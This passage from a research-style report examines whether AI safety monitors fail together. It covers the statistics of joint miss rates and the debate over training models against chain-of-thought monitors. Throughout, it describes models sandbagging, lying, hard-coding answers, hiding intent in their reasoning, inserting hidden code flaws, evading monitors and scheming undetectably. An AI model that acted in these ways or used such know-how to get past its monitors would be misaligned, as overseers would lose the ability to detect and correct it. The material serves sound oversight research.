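4. Label the harmful acts using a source outside the stack.
5. Run every monitor on the same saved work, once at its old threshold and once at a threshold reset to the old false alarm rate.
6. Repeat the penalized runs with each of the other monitors in the reward.

With six monitors and five seeds, this takes 30 penalized runs and five control runs. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that holding out is a matter of degree, so the held-out monitors should differ from monitor 1 by varying amounts. A probe that a lab fits after training never affected the reward, but it may still fail in the same cases as one that did.

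Deciding in advance what counts as failure makes it harder to explain away a bad result. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) did this for twelve small monitors that approved or blocked payments, and reported a negative result when one of the main hypotheses failed.

Ordinary training can weaken monitors too, so the lab needs the control runs to measure the penalty's effect, which is the difference between the two groups. The lab could add a third group of runs whose penalty comes from the true labels with random errors, like the simulated monitors of Wong and colleagues. If the held-out monitors get worse only when the real monitor 1 sets the penalty, monitor 1's systematic errors are the likely cause.

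For claims about training, the sample size is the number of training runs, however many answers each run produces. When Zhou and Tao changed only the random seed, cheating rates with one monitor ranged from 16% to 94%. If training ruins a held-out monitor in one run out of five, a lab that does five runs has a 33% chance of missing the problem. It needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The lab should report every run, including those with too little misbehavior to test the monitors, because the penalty worked in those runs.

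In the Aether runs, monitors that lost accuracy tended to lose it gradually, so a lab can use checkpoints to see when the decline began. Checkpoints also allow a fairer comparison between a penalized policy and a control policy, which may misbehave at very different rates after the same number of steps.

The monitors have to stay the same throughout the measurement. While Yang was collecting verdicts from one judge, the provider ran 50 of the 112 batches on a different model version than he had requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was the version name recorded with each call. A lab that overlooked such a switch could mistake its effects for those of training.

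### Deciding which acts were harmful

Programming tasks are convenient because hidden tests can show that code doesn't work, regardless of what the monitors conclude. Intent is harder to label. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that intent depends on the agent as well as the record of what happened, since the same wrong answer may be deception by one agent and an honest mistake by another. Labels are more reliable if they describe what an action did instead of why the policy took it.

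A few mislabeled acts can account for most of a measured joint miss rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 acts labeled harmful are really harmless. Two good monitors will correctly pass nearly all of them, and the lab will record a joint miss rate of about 1% even if no harmful act got past both. Errors of this size are realistic. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that when identical answers were sent to the same language-model grader more than once, its two verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded disagreed for 4.7% of pairs.

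People should therefore check every apparent joint miss, which is feasible when there are few. They should also check a sample of the acts that were labeled harmless and that no monitor flagged, because the count leaves out any harmful act among them. If a language model with the monitors' blind spots produced the labels, it would mislabel the same harmful acts that the monitors missed.

Another option, suggested in *Calibrating alignment evals*, is to train models to have specific, known faults and measure how many an evaluation detects. Suppose 3% of a model's answers fail an evaluation that raises no false alarms. If the evaluation detects 99% of faults, about 3% of the answers are bad, but if it detects only 60%, 5% are bad.

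### What four candidate numbers show

Suppose a lab has tested two monitors on 1,000 harmful acts before training.

| | Monitor 2 catches | Monitor 2 misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 catches | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Monitor 1 misses | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The joint miss rate is 4%. Monitor 2 misses 40 of monitor 1's 100 misses, so its conditional miss rate is 40%. The product rule predicts a joint miss rate of 0.10 × 0.08, or 0.8%, and the true rate is five times that. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and *j* is the joint miss rate, the correlation between the monitors' errors is

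φ = (*j* − *m*₁*m*₂) / √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)),

which comes to 0.39. The next table compares this pair with three others, again per 1,000 harmful acts.

| Situation | Monitor 1 misses | Monitor 2 misses | Both miss | Conditional miss rate of monitor 2 | Correlation | Ratio to product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 80 | 40 | 40% | 0.39 | 5 |
| After training against monitor 1 | 950 | 382 | 380 | 40% | 0.16 | 1.05 |
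| Two very accurate monitors | 10 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.19 | 20 |
| A strong monitor and a weak one | 20 | 400 | 20 | 100% | 0.17 | 2.5 |

The second row applies the selection effect from the section on probability models. Neither monitor changes, but the mix of harmful acts does, so monitor 1 now misses 95% of them instead of 10%. The joint miss rate rises from 4% to 38%, yet the correlation and the ratio both make the layers look more independent. The conditional miss rate stays at 40%.

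Yang uses another measure, the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate:

*n* = ln *j* / ln √(*m*₁*m*₂).

The measure also looks better after training, rising from 1.33 to 1.91. To guard against this, Yang reports the lowest value possible given the two miss rates, which here rises from 1.05 to 1.90. The trained pair is only 0.01 above that minimum, so it is almost as dependent as it could be.

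When miss rates are low, the ratio can look alarming even though the stack works well. In the third row it is 20, yet only two acts in 1,000 get past both monitors. With one fewer joint miss, the ratio would fall to 10. Correlations are also unstable when misses are rare. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same test three times on a safeguard that blocked nearly every attack, and the correlation between runs was 0.66 for two of the pairs and 0.31 for the third. The correlation is undefined for a monitor that never misses.

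When monitors have different miss rates, their correlation can be low even if one of them adds nothing, which is why Ali adjusts it. The ratio has the same weakness. It can't exceed 1 divided by the larger miss rate, so in the fourth row it is only 2.5, even though monitor 2 catches nothing that monitor 1 misses.

A lab should therefore judge the stack by its joint miss rate and use the conditional miss rate to decide whether a layer is worth keeping. Correlation, Jha's division of agreement into two parts and the Aether slopes can help explain why failures overlap, but they don't measure how much harm gets through.

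The lab also has to count how often the policy misbehaves. If 30% of attempts were harmful before training, and training raised the share of harmful attempts that go undetected from 4% to 38%, misbehavior would have to fall below about 3.2% of attempts (0.30 × 0.04 / 0.38) for less harm to go undetected than before training.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers a way to find out why a monitor's miss rate has risen. It compares the monitor's miss rate on flaws that a model produced itself with its rate on flaws from an independent source. If monitor 2 misses 38% of the trained policy's harmful acts but still misses only 8% of planted ones, the ratio is about 4.8. The monitor catches planted acts as well as before, so the policy's acts must have become harder to catch.

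### Overlap on acts, goals and whole stacks

These numbers all require both monitors to judge the same acts. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish failure on the same acts from two quantities that researchers easily confuse with it: whether the same harmful goals succeed against each safeguard when attackers adapt to each one separately, and how often attackers succeed against the assembled stack. Measuring one of the three does not determine the other two.

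For the comparison of goals, they first ran the same attack repeatedly on a model with no safeguards. The results of two runs had an average correlation of 0.62, because some goals are easier to achieve than others. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.026, which is well within the noise. Without the baseline, a correlation of 0.6 between two safeguards would have looked like strong evidence of a shared weakness.

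Measuring the layers separately also underestimated how often the assembled stack would refuse harmless requests. The predicted refusal rate on one set of these requests was 60%, but the actual rate was 83%. A lab should therefore test the layers together, arranged as it will deploy them, as well as one at a time.

### How many harmful cases a lab needs

Suppose a lab wants to show that its joint miss rate is below 0.1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no joint misses in *n* independent harmful cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when *p* = 0.001, so

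*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

With no joint misses, the number of cases needed is approximately 3/*p*, or 3,000 when the limit *p* is 0.1%. If the lab sees one joint miss, it needs about 4,700 cases for the same conclusion, and if it sees two, about 6,300. A stack whose true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, still has a 78% chance of failing the test by producing at least one joint miss in 2,995 cases.

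A perfect result on a small test is much weaker evidence. In one of Yang's three sets of actions, none of the 129 harmful cases got past both the rule layer and a judge, but by the same calculation, the joint miss rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

Testing each layer separately and multiplying the miss rates assumes the independence that the lab is trying to test. The method needs few cases, since fewer than 100 without a miss would establish that a layer misses at most 3.2%. Two such layers would have a joint miss rate of at most about 0.1% if they were independent.

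Estimating a conditional miss rate also takes a lot of data, because only the harmful acts that monitor 1 misses count. In the invented example, 100 such misses give an estimate of 40%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. If monitor 1 missed only 1% of harmful acts, the lab would need 10,000 acts for the same precision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the conditional miss rate from 40% to 50%, the lab would need about 385 of monitor 1's misses from before training and another 385 from after. At the example's miss rates, it would need about 3,850 harmful acts to get the first set but only about 400 to get the second.

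A test that finds no link between two layers' failures may be too weak to detect one. Before calculating whether his data showed independence, Yang defined it as a miss by one layer changing the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two. None of the four pairs of rule layer and judge met this standard, mainly because 560 harmful cases left too much uncertainty. All four met a looser standard, but so did two judges that clearly shared errors, so Yang rejected that standard as too weak. A lab can run the same check by including a pair of monitors that it knows fail together. If the test can't detect their link, finding no link in the other pairs is weak evidence that they fail independently. Redwood Research raised a similar concern about OpenAI's study of accidentally graded reasoning, in which the effect on the grader could have been too weak to notice but strong enough to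 damage monitorability.

### Why related cases count for less

The 3,000 cases have to be independent, but labs often produce many versions of the same case. If a monitor misses one version, it will probably miss others. With *m* versions of each case and a correlation *r* between the results for two versions, *n* cases are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For 300 cases with ten versions each and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 3,000/3.7, or about 810. With no joint misses, the lab could then claim only that the rate is below about 0.37%.

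Drawing many cases from the same tasks can substantially reduce the effective sample size. In one test by Griffin and colleagues, a monitor missed 23.0% of 100 harmful cases, many of which shared tasks. Their 95% interval, which accounts for this, runs from 10.8% to 36.8%, about as wide as 40 independent cases would give.

If a test finds no joint misses, the lab can't use it to estimate *r*, because every version had the same result. Unless the lab has another source for *r*, the cautious choice is to count each group of versions as one case.

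### Whether the test cases resemble real misconduct

More data reduces random error, but not the error from testing on cases that differ from the harmful acts a deployed policy would commit. Griffin and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, kept the monitor and tasks the same and changed only how they generated the harmful cases, and the monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23.0%. With only the two methods they already had, they would have measured at most 0.5% and might have called the monitor robust. They tried to produce harder cases for several weeks with limited success before three approaches worked, so even a long series of low miss rates can be misleading.

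Two sets of cases can also reveal different weaknesses even when their average miss rates are similar. The monitor missed 20.8% of one set and 22.7% of another. On one kind of harmful act, it missed none of the cases in the first set and 74% of those in the second. On another kind, it missed 33% of the cases in the first set and none in the second. A lab that used only one set might choose a second layer that covers the wrong weakness.

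Generated cases can contain traces of how testers made them, which may make a monitor more or less likely to flag a case. If two monitors react to the same trace, the test will show an overlap that might not occur with real cases. Real misconduct can also have features that no test includes. In an incident that Anthropic later analyzed, its monitoring pipeline flagged about 1% of a model's actions with access to the model's reasoning and about 50% without it. Griffin and colleagues know of no published method of generating cases that has produced the same kind of reasoning.

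They conclude that anyone who uses such a test as evidence about deployment must argue explicitly that its cases are informative. One common argument is that the cases are harder than anything likely to occur. This is reassuring if the monitor does well, but if the monitor does badly, the lab can dismiss the cases as unrealistic. The lab should therefore decide which cases count before it sees the results.

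A single attack can change the conclusion. Zanolini hypothesized that the twelve monitors met the condition for a rule that would block every bad payment and allow every good one under all the tested attacks. One attack refuted this hypothesis, and a test set without that attack would have supported it. As Zanolini notes, a result of zero applies only to the attacks the researchers tried.

A lab can limit the problem by combining recorded incidents, planted faults, cases from several red teams and the trained policy's own harmful acts. It should report results for each source separately, because an average across sources depends on how many cases happen to come from each.

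### How a held-out monitor wears out

A held-out monitor's verdicts can influence which policy a team keeps, even if they are never added to the reward. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its training method, and each resulting policy commits 100 harmful acts. The held-out monitor flags 80 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 5, because some policies happen to commit more of the acts it misses. If the team keeps the policy with the fewest flags, that policy will have about 71 on average. The monitor then misses about 29 acts instead of 20, but the team sees only the drop in flags. With 100 versions, the kept policy would have about 67 flags on average.

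Adjusting the training in response to flagged cases can have the same effect more slowly. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that there are many ways for companies to accidentally put pressure on properties they meant to hold out, and that their evaluations can then badly mislead them.

Measured in bits of information, this pressure is usually much weaker than a penalty in the reward. A pass-or-fail check conveys at most one bit, so ten checks convey at most ten. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, each training step produced 256 answers, and a verdict on every answer could convey up to 256 bits. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* notes that machine learning teams routinely use validation scores to choose what to try next. They can overfit to those scores, but in practice this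 is much less of a problem than overfitting to training data. But detailed scores and flagged examples convey more than a pass or a fail, so a monitor that returns them loses its value as a test after fewer checks.

*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* points out that checking the monitor a few times during training gives a lab a better chance of noticing damage, but that the lab can easily end up optimizing for the checks. In an experiment, researchers can avoid this conflict by saving the checkpoints and scoring them only after every run has finished. A lab training a model for release can't always wait, but it could choose a small number of checks in advance and use them only to decide whether to continue or stop, while keeping one monitor and one set of cases unused until the final decision. If it restarts training after each failure until a model passes, every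 restart counts as another check.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping test cases secret and replacing them regularly, because an adversary who learns them can optimize against them. New cases can show that a monitor has become less effective, but they can't repair it if the policy has already moved toward the acts it misses.

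## Ways to keep layers separate and the dispute over training against monitors

A lab that keeps a monitor's verdicts out of training preserves the monitor's value as a test, but gives up a way to train out the misbehavior the monitor finds. AI safety researchers have debated this trade-off mostly in blog posts and comment threads. Few of them argue that labs should always or never train against monitors, and much of the disagreement is about whether a lab can find a second monitor that won't fail in the same cases as the first.

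### The case for keeping monitors out of training

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the strictest rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), which is that developers should train a model only on its outputs, not on any technique they use to examine how it arrives at them. Developers use such techniques to detect misbehavior, and Mowshowitz expects training on them to teach the model to obscure its thinking. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a similar warning from the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favors aligned thoughts and partly favors unaligned ones that are harder to detect.

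A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, recommended keeping monitors as far from training as possible for now. Training against a monitor destroys its value as a measuring device, and the commenter thought probes and similar tools weren't yet good enough to replace it. Companies also have an incentive to declare success, and they can more easily pretend the training worked once a model's reasoning looks clean, because skeptics have lost the most obvious evidence that something is wrong.

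The post's author replied that keeping monitors separate may not always be practical or correct. Some misbehavior is frequent but does little harm each time, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A lab learns little from seeing the same failure again, and it can't confidently use the model for safety research until the failure is gone. This reply is most convincing when the lab can check the result by other means. For example, hidden tests can reveal whether a model still hard-codes its answers. Sandbagging is harder to check because a model that sandbags can look like one that tries and fails.

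Supporters of training against monitors also argue that if a monitor stops working, the lab can build a better one. Critics answer that the lab often won't know whether training has fixed the model or only made the monitor unable to detect the problem.

### The case for training on more signals

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for the behavior developers want. Developers accept training on outputs and mostly reject training on chains of thought, but Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow one and forbid the other. Training on activations might let a developer target properties that are hard to specify from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda defends research on such training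 but is unsure whether labs should use it on frontier models.

The researcher Bronson Schoen replied that the difference is whether a held-out detector remains. A developer who trains on behavior can still check the reasoning behind it, and then the activations behind the reasoning. If the developer trains on activations and the misbehavior disappears from them, the developer has no deeper layer left to check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique until someone proves that it hides misbehavior, which he considers the wrong burden of proof.

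Nanda answered that activations support many different tools, so a nonlinear probe might still work after training has broken a linear one, and that outside researchers could test for damage fairly easily. The evidence is mixed on whether other monitors survive training against one. Held-out probes stayed accurate when Wehner and Fritz trained a model against other probes, but in the Aether experiments, training against a probe damaged language-model monitors that read only text.

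Daniel Kokotajlo agrees with Nanda that no strong principle separates training on behavior from training on reasoning. But he insists that developers should keep at least one test out of training, along with anything remotely similar to it, and he considers the chain of thought the best candidate for that test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes a similar position. It favors training on some signals and reserving others, though it also suggests that training on all of them might be safe if they were diverse enough.

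### Experiments that favor careful training

The best evidence for training against monitors comes from studies in which penalizing what the monitor caught made models honest. Chris Cundy, in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, describes one by the research group FAR.AI, in which ordinary training would have rewarded lies that the detector missed. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, models trained with reinforcement learning lied more than 85% of the time if the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and less than 25% of the time if it caught more than about 80%. Models also became honest when they were strongly penalized for moving away from an honest starting model, or when the training method learned from a fixed set of answers. These results fit the Aether finding that strong monitors are safer to train against than weak ones. A lab would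 still need to know how many of the remaining lies its other layers miss.

The same post describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to insert hidden flaws into code. One monitor read only the code, and the other also read the model's reasoning. When only one monitor was used to penalize the model, the model could use its reasoning to get more flaws past that monitor. When both were used, it couldn't do this without alerting the monitor that read its reasoning. This suggests that two different monitors may be hard to evade together. However, a lab that trained against both would need a third monitor to check the result.

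Some of the evidence against training against monitors may overstate the danger. Mowshowitz's rule drew support from an OpenAI experiment in which penalized models learned to hide their intent in the chain of thought. Another researcher, Josh Levy, objected that the monitor used in the reward read the reasoning but not the actions, so a model could escape the penalty by changing only its reasoning. If the monitor had read both, solving the task honestly might have been easier than evading the monitor.

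Kaufmann and colleagues, whose abstract the post quotes, predict the outcome by comparing the reward for outputs with the reward for reasoning. The two conflict if, for example, a model earns the task reward by hard-coding but is penalized for reasoning that reveals it. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made reasoning harder to monitor. They also predict that unrelated rewards will have no effect and that rewards favoring the same behavior will help. If so, rewarding legible reasoning is less risky than penalizing reasoning that reveals a hack.

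A lab can also respond to a flagged case without penalizing it. It can close the loophole that made the hack possible, discard the attempt, or work out which principle the model violated and train the model to reason about that principle. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a plain penalty is the response most likely to teach a model to hide its misbehavior. But discarding flagged attempts isn't always enough. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers removed the detected hacks from one model's work and trained a second model on the rest, and the second model still learned to hack.

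### When removing detectable schemers backfires

*When should we train against a scheming monitor* turns the dispute into a calculation. It divides the models that training might produce into aligned models, schemers that the monitor can detect and schemers that it can't. Call their probabilities before training *A*, *W* and *S*. If training removes the detectable schemers and does nothing else, the probability of an undetectable schemer rises from *S* to

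*S* / (*A* + *S*).

Training may also favor aligned models. Let *R* be the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers after training, divided by the same ratio before. For *S* not to rise, aligned models have to take up the whole probability that detectable schemers used to have. The ratio after training must then be at least (*A* + *W*)/*S*, and dividing by the original ratio, *A*/*S*, gives

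*R* ≥ 1 + *W*/*A*.

The post's example sets *A* at 0.3 and *W* at 0.6, so *R* has to be at least 3.

| Situation | Aligned | Detectable schemer | Undetectable schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| After training with *R* = 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| After training with *R* = 3 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The more often a monitor detects scheming across different versions of a model, the larger *W* is and the more cautious a lab should be under the formula. If *A* were 0.8 and *W* only 0.1, an *R* of 1.125 would be enough.

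This threshold counts only undetectable schemers and treats detectable ones as harmless. But a lab that would never release a model it had caught scheming could restart training each time the monitor detects scheming. If the runs are independent, the lab has a 25% chance of ending up with an undetectable schemer, as in the second row. Compared with that, any *R* above 1 is an improvement. The two sides may therefore disagree partly because they imagine different alternatives to training against the monitor.

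Measuring *R* is the harder problem. The post suggests training against some monitors and evaluating with others that seem uncorrelated, but the commenter who opposed training doubted that anyone could find enough of them. A measurement error could reverse the decision. Suppose the true *R* is 1, and a held-out monitor catches every schemer that the training monitor misses before training, but only a third of them afterward. The lab will count about 92% of models as aligned and 8% as schemers. It will calculate an *R* of about 3.7 and conclude that training helped, although the true chance of an undetectable schemer has risen from 10% to 25%.

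### How much safety comes from detection

Another commenter said labs should "obviously sometimes" train against monitors, partly because a lab could deploy several models and train only some of them this way. If a lab could deploy only one model, the commenter tentatively put the chance that it should train that model against the monitor at about 35%. The answer depends on how much safety comes from the model's alignment and how much from detecting its misbehavior. If monitoring contributes little, a lab loses little by training against the monitor. The commenter expects developers to rely more on alignment over time and so to gradually start training against monitors.

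Labs use monitors to learn whether their models are aligned. OpenAI, for example, relies on chains of thought for this. A lab that gave up its monitors because its model seemed well aligned would lose much of its ability to discover that it was wrong. Gradual training helps only if some other source of evidence can replace the monitors.

The number of training runs a lab can afford matters too. Matt MacDermott, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, favors discarding models that fail a test over training on the test. In his example only 18% of models pass, so a lab would need between five and six runs on average to get one that does. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, uses a hypothetical cost of $10 billion per run, for an average total of about $56 billion. A lab that could afford only one run might release the model even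 if it failed, in which case keeping the test out of training would do little good.

The reply compares the two approaches with Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

In MacDermott's example, 10% of models are aligned, and aligned models pass the test 9 times as often as misaligned ones, so half of the models that pass are aligned. If training on the test made it worthless, both kinds would pass at the same rate, and training would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 50% to get the same result.

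MacDermott concedes that a weak test gives little protection. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. He suggests that several independent tests could make up for this. Requiring models to pass three such tests would raise the figure to about 7.5%, but it would stay at about 2% if the tests always gave the same result.

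### What the UK expert study recommends

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) is the study behind AISI's warning in May that AI systems might become harder to oversee. Its 25 interviewees came from frontier developers, government, nonprofit groups and universities. *Loss of Oversight* recommends that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training. According to a summary by Jordan Taylor, its lead author, these sources should also be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones used in training. This standard is stricter than just keeping a monitor's verdicts out of the reward. The held-out judges in Wong and colleagues' experiment met the weaker standard but still showed most of the trained judge's drop in accuracy.

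The study also advises developers to use a variety of existing techniques now, since these could probably have prevented some past failures of oversight. Developers should state which properties of their models a safety claim relies on and forecast whether those properties will last. Otherwise a safety argument could stop being valid without anyone noticing. Where possible, they should preserve reasoning and memory as text and keep logs that let people reconstruct an incident.

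These recommendations are expert judgment, and Taylor notes that not every interviewee endorses them. AISI reports that the experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions, with added safeguards such as blocking, will be enough to prevent harm. If it is enough, training on a model's reasoning is less risky. They also disagreed about whether training a model to support oversight, for example by being honest about its actions, will carry over to real use. Interviews can't measure how often one monitor catches what another misses. Taylor lists research into which monitors are likely to fail together among the work he would most like to see.

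### Practical options

| Option | Main cost | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve some monitors | A lost training signal | Tested, with mixed results |
| Separate data, base models and teams | Duplicated work | Partly tested; separate teams only proposed for monitors |
| Read different inputs | Access to more of the system | Tested, with mixed results |
| Reset thresholds after training | New labeled cases | Proposed |
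| Retrain monitors on fresh cases | Red-team work and labeling | Tested on single monitors |
| Stop a run when a held-out monitor degrades | Abandoned training runs | Proposed |
| Let outsiders hold reserved tests | Staff, access and confidentiality | Proposed |

**Reserving monitors.** Most of the other options require this, but a lab has to enforce it. OpenAI aims to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains of thought, which leaves room for weak or indirect pressure. It has also accidentally graded reasoning, which shows that even a clear rule can fail without technical checks. Reserving a monitor also doesn't guarantee that it is accurate, as the Aether experiments found, so a lab needs evidence that its particular pair of monitors stays separate.

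**Separating data, models and teams.** Engineers separate cables, designers and maintenance crews to remove shared causes of failure. For monitors, the cheapest steps are probably using different prompts and different attack data. All four judges in Wong and colleagues' experiment used the same prompt, which would have cost almost nothing to change. Separate pretraining is much more expensive. It reduced shared errors modestly in Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, and Jha found no measurable benefit from pairing monitors of different lineages. A lab that uses another company's model may also have to send that company confidential records. Separate teams might avoid shared misconceptions, but programmers at two universities made the same mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

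**Reading different inputs.** Choosing layers that read different inputs is the most promising approach before training, because Yang's text-matching rules and language-model judge overlapped far less than two judges did. It is less reliable after training, since a policy's reasoning, actions and activations can all change together, so a lab that relies on it should test the layers again after each major round of training. *Loss of Oversight* treats monitoring actions alone as an insufficient minimum. Taylor's summary describes simple probes as ready for some uses and more advanced ways of reading activations as immature.

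**Resetting thresholds.** The Aether results imply that resetting a held-out monitor's threshold could recover much of its value, but Yudelson did not test this. Setting a new threshold at a chosen false alarm rate requires only harmless cases from the trained policy. Testing whether the new threshold works also requires harmful cases, which are harder to obtain. Resetting is easy enough to do routinely, but it repairs only evasion, not degradation.

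**Retraining monitors.** AISI's red-team exercise and Merkelbach and Hobbhahn's experiments both produced monitors that missed fewer attacks, but neither showed that the improved monitor caught more of what other layers missed. If a lab retrains a monitor after it has finished training the policy, the policy can't adapt to the new version. Nanda worries more about developers repeatedly retraining probes while using their scores to train the policy. He expects this to be more effective, but thinks it might teach a model to stop representing information in a form that probes can read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that training against refitted probes reduced harmful help where training against fixed ones had failed, and that new probes still worked afterwards. That result counts against Nanda's worry, though it comes mainly from a fixed set of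 test examples.

**Stopping a run.** *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who proposes keeping a reserve of data and interpretability tools and aborting the whole process if any of them detects a problem. But a degraded monitor may raise no alarm, so the lab also has to check the monitor on labeled cases from the current policy. In the Aether runs, accuracy tended to fall gradually, which would give a lab time to act.

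Millidge also suggests examining a model more strictly the more rounds of training it has gone through, much as statisticians demand stronger evidence when they run many tests. Suppose each bad policy has a 5% chance of passing the final check by luck. If a lab tries 20 bad policies independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If a stricter check cuts each policy's chance to 0.25%, the overall chance falls to about 5%. The stricter check will also reject more good policies, so the lab will need additional runs.

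### Tests that outsiders hold

An outside evaluator could keep the reserved cases secret and tell the developer only whether the model passed. The developer then couldn't train on flagged examples or use detailed scores to choose between policies. The evaluator, rather than people who want to release the model, would also decide whether it passed, which partly addresses the worry about institutional incentives. However, a developer that can keep trying could still learn from pass-or-fail results, so the evaluator would have to limit the number of attempts.

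*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that such an arrangement is difficult because each side may need information that the other wants to keep private. For a reserved monitor, the evaluator would want to hide the test cases, while the developer would want to protect the model's weights and reasoning. But a probe needs the model's activations, and running a test on the developer's computers may reveal the test cases to the developer.

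Outsiders also need enough staff and someone to check their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for credible oversight of auditors, a rapid increase in their number and clear rules on liability. It proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels to standardize what different audits can conclude. The first level would be a baseline for frontier AI, and the second a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An outside evaluator could still miss the same cases as the developer's monitors if it used the developer's own model as a grader or the same list of known attacks.

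Without such tests, outsiders depend on the figures companies choose to publish. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. If the monitors flagged 90% of attacks and later filters discarded a third of those, reviewers would see only 60%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every case that employees flag independently, which proves little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. GovAI recommends that companies report what share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, and what share of synthetic attacks their monitors send to human review.
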